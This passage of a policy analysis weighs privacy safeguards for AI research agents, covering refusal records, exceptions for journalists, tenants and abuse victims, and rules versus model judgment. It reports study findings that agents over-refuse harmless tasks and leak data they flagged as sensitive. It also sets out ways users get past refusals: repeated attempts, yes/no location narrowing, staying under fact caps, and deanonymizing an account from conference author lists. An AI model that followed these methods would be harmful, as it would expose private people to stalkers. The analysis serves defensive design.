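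**Reviewing only the finished report** interferes least with users but gives the weakest protection. A reviewer would approve both of the man's answers and would not see what the agent had read and left out, such as the names that Gemini retrieved but did not give in Wen and Li's tests.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites a review that found only one kind of control, information-flow control, that covers inferences across sessions. It attaches labels to each piece of data that carry over to everything derived from it. But the labels have to last as long as the data, so this also requires a record.

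A developer could keep a much smaller record by starting it only after a refusal. If the agent declined to say where Ruth is, the system would store her name, the account and the kind of request for 30 days, and check later questions from that account against them. This would catch the common case of someone who asks openly and then tries to get the answer indirectly. It would miss the man who planned ahead, but the developer would not have a file on every person users had looked up.

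### Users with a good reason

The case of a **journalist tracing an official's property** shows that the draft's scope is wrong. The draft protects only private people, so it lets an agent report a mayor's home address, illnesses and children's school along with the mayor's land deals. Protection should depend on the fact as well as the person. The agent could report who owns a house, what they paid and who sold it to them, and leave out the address. If the mayor voted to rezone the land next door, the location is part of the story, and the agent can give it after confirming the vote in the council's minutes. If the mayor's brother is the owner on paper, the agent would report that purchase but nothing else about him.

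This exception depends on the mayor's public office and the vote, both of which an agent can look up, so users don't have to prove they are journalists. Press freedom is a good reason for a developer to allow such research, but requiring a press card would exclude bloggers and ordinary voters.

A **tenant checking a landlord** needs to know whether the landlord owns the building, has a license, and has a history of safety violations or eviction cases. The draft allows all of this, but property records often list an owner's mailing address, which may be a home. The agent can read the record for the owner's name and omit the address, unless the landlord has given no other address for legal notices. The draft needs a small exception for that case, and the tenant's lease would usually show whether it applies.

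**A company doing due diligence**, perhaps before buying a business or appointing a director, will collect more than ten facts almost at once. When the agent asks why, "due diligence" could justify nearly anything. A developer can fix this by listing what the phrase covers: offices held, lawsuits, bankruptcies, sanctions and professional licenses, including those under earlier names. The list would exclude a director's religion and how they spend Tuesday evenings. The developer can also verify more about a company than about a private user, since there is a contract and staff who can review the logs. If the subject is a job applicant, consumer reporting law may also apply.

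**A request from someone afraid of a violent former partner** is the hardest case. Suppose a woman writes that her former husband broke her arm, and asks whether he has moved near her children's school. She may urgently need the answer. But a man looking for a wife who has fled could send the same message with the roles reversed, and an agent could not tell the two requests apart from the text alone.

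An agent can sometimes find out that a protective order exists between two named people, but it can't tell which of them is typing. Knowing the case number doesn't identify the user, because the person the order restrains also has a copy. Checking the user's identity would establish who is asking but not what they intend to do. It would also require frightened people to hand over documents that show where they live.

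An exception that lets the agent answer only yes or no, for instance to "Does he live within five miles of the school?", can still reveal where a person lives. Each answer can give up to one bit of information, so if a city is divided into 1,024 squares, ten well-chosen questions can narrow the person's home to one of them. To stop this, the agent would need to remember every question, which brings back the problem of records.

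The two mistakes also have different consequences. A woman the agent refuses can still go to the police, a court or a domestic violence service, though they may be slow. If the agent helps the wrong person, someone may die, as Amy Boyer did after a broker sold her workplace address. An agent should therefore decline to locate the former partner but help with the rest, such as explaining how to apply for a protective order or be notified when someone leaves jail. An advocate who has met the woman and seen her medical records can make a decision that the agent can't, and rewording the draft would not fix this.

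Boyer's death also shows a flaw in how the draft treats ordinary careers. The draft forbids reporting regular whereabouts, but an employer's name often reveals where somebody is on weekdays. The agent could name the employer and omit the office, floor and hours, but this wouldn't protect people whose firm has only one office.

### Subjects who differ

Public officials give up some privacy because they hold power over others, so an agent should be freer with facts about how they use that power. People who are briefly in the news usually have no such power. If a stranger films a woman arguing on a train, a thousand people may post about her within a week, and all of them may want the name of her employer. Each user asks for only one fact, so the cap of ten never applies, and the draft would let the agent tell them all.

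A better rule would treat her as private except for the event. The agent could explain what happened on the train and what she said about it afterwards, but not where she works. This rule doesn't settle when an event stops being news. An agent could treat a years-old incident more cautiously than one from last week, much as the Sixth Circuit did with old booking photographs, but any exact cutoff would be arbitrary.

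When the user is trying to find out who someone is, the agent has to decide whether to protect that person before it knows whether they are a private individual. An anonymous account that praises a new highway might belong to a retired teacher or to the minister's press secretary, and the agent can't find out which without doing what the draft forbids.

Chen and colleagues gave an example of how little information the search may need. Someone posts a conference's acceptance email with the identifying details covered up, and says it is for their "first paper". In another post they praise the food near campus, and the platform shows which city they are in. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations, so an agent can find the person's name by looking for first authors at universities in that city.

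The draft's rule against naming anonymous accounts should therefore stand, even though it will sometimes protect the press secretary. Victims of threats can ask for help from the platform or a court, which can order the company that holds the name to disclose it. As an exception, if an account publicly claims to belong to a ministry, the agent can check that claim on the ministry's website.

### Should trained judgment decide instead?

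Nearly every fix so far adds an exception, which suggests that rules may be the wrong form of guidance. A thoughtful person sees at once how the mayor, the landlord and the woman on the train differ, but those differences are hard to capture in a list. A stalker who knows the published rule can also stay just under its limit, collecting nine facts if the agent asks questions at ten. A model with good judgment might notice that a charity race organizer would hardly need to know about one particular runner.

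Experiments by Patil and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. Agents that guessed at the questioner's purpose blocked most harmful queries. Of the three models tested, GPT-5 had the best overall balance, and the researchers suggested that more capable models may be better at this kind of reasoning. But agents using this method also failed to complete many harmless tasks, because their suspicion led them to refuse honest users too.

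An agent may also recognize a problem and still fail to act on it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites research in which models identified sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. Judging a user's motives from their writing could introduce prejudice. In the study by Zaman and Garimella, the model misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from elsewhere, often because it treated technical skill as a sign of being Western and male. An agent that relied on similar impressions to decide who sounds like a stalker would make similar mistakes, and the users it refused could not see why.

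A determined user can also get past a model's judgment by repeating the request. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one answer. A fixed check outside the model gives the same result every time, so repeating a blocked request does not help. But any gap in the rule also stays open for everyone until the developer fixes it.

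The best argument for rules is that they let someone else check the agent's decisions on Ruth's behalf. Unlike the user, she will never know that anyone asked about her, so she cannot complain about a bad decision. Jenkins and colleagues pointed out that without explicit limits on what an agent may do, an organization cannot meaningfully measure compliance. If a rule forbids reporting where a private person regularly goes, a tester who finds Ruth's Tuesday schedule in a report can call it a violation, but if the rule is "use good judgment", the tester can say only that they would have decided differently.

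An agent could use judgment to refuse something the rules allow, such as the question about Ruth's club, but not to allow something they forbid. Patil and colleagues' voting method worked similarly, since any agent could block an answer but none could force one through. Developers would still need to test for excessive refusals. The agent would also still refuse the woman with the broken arm, even if it correctly guessed that she was telling the truth.
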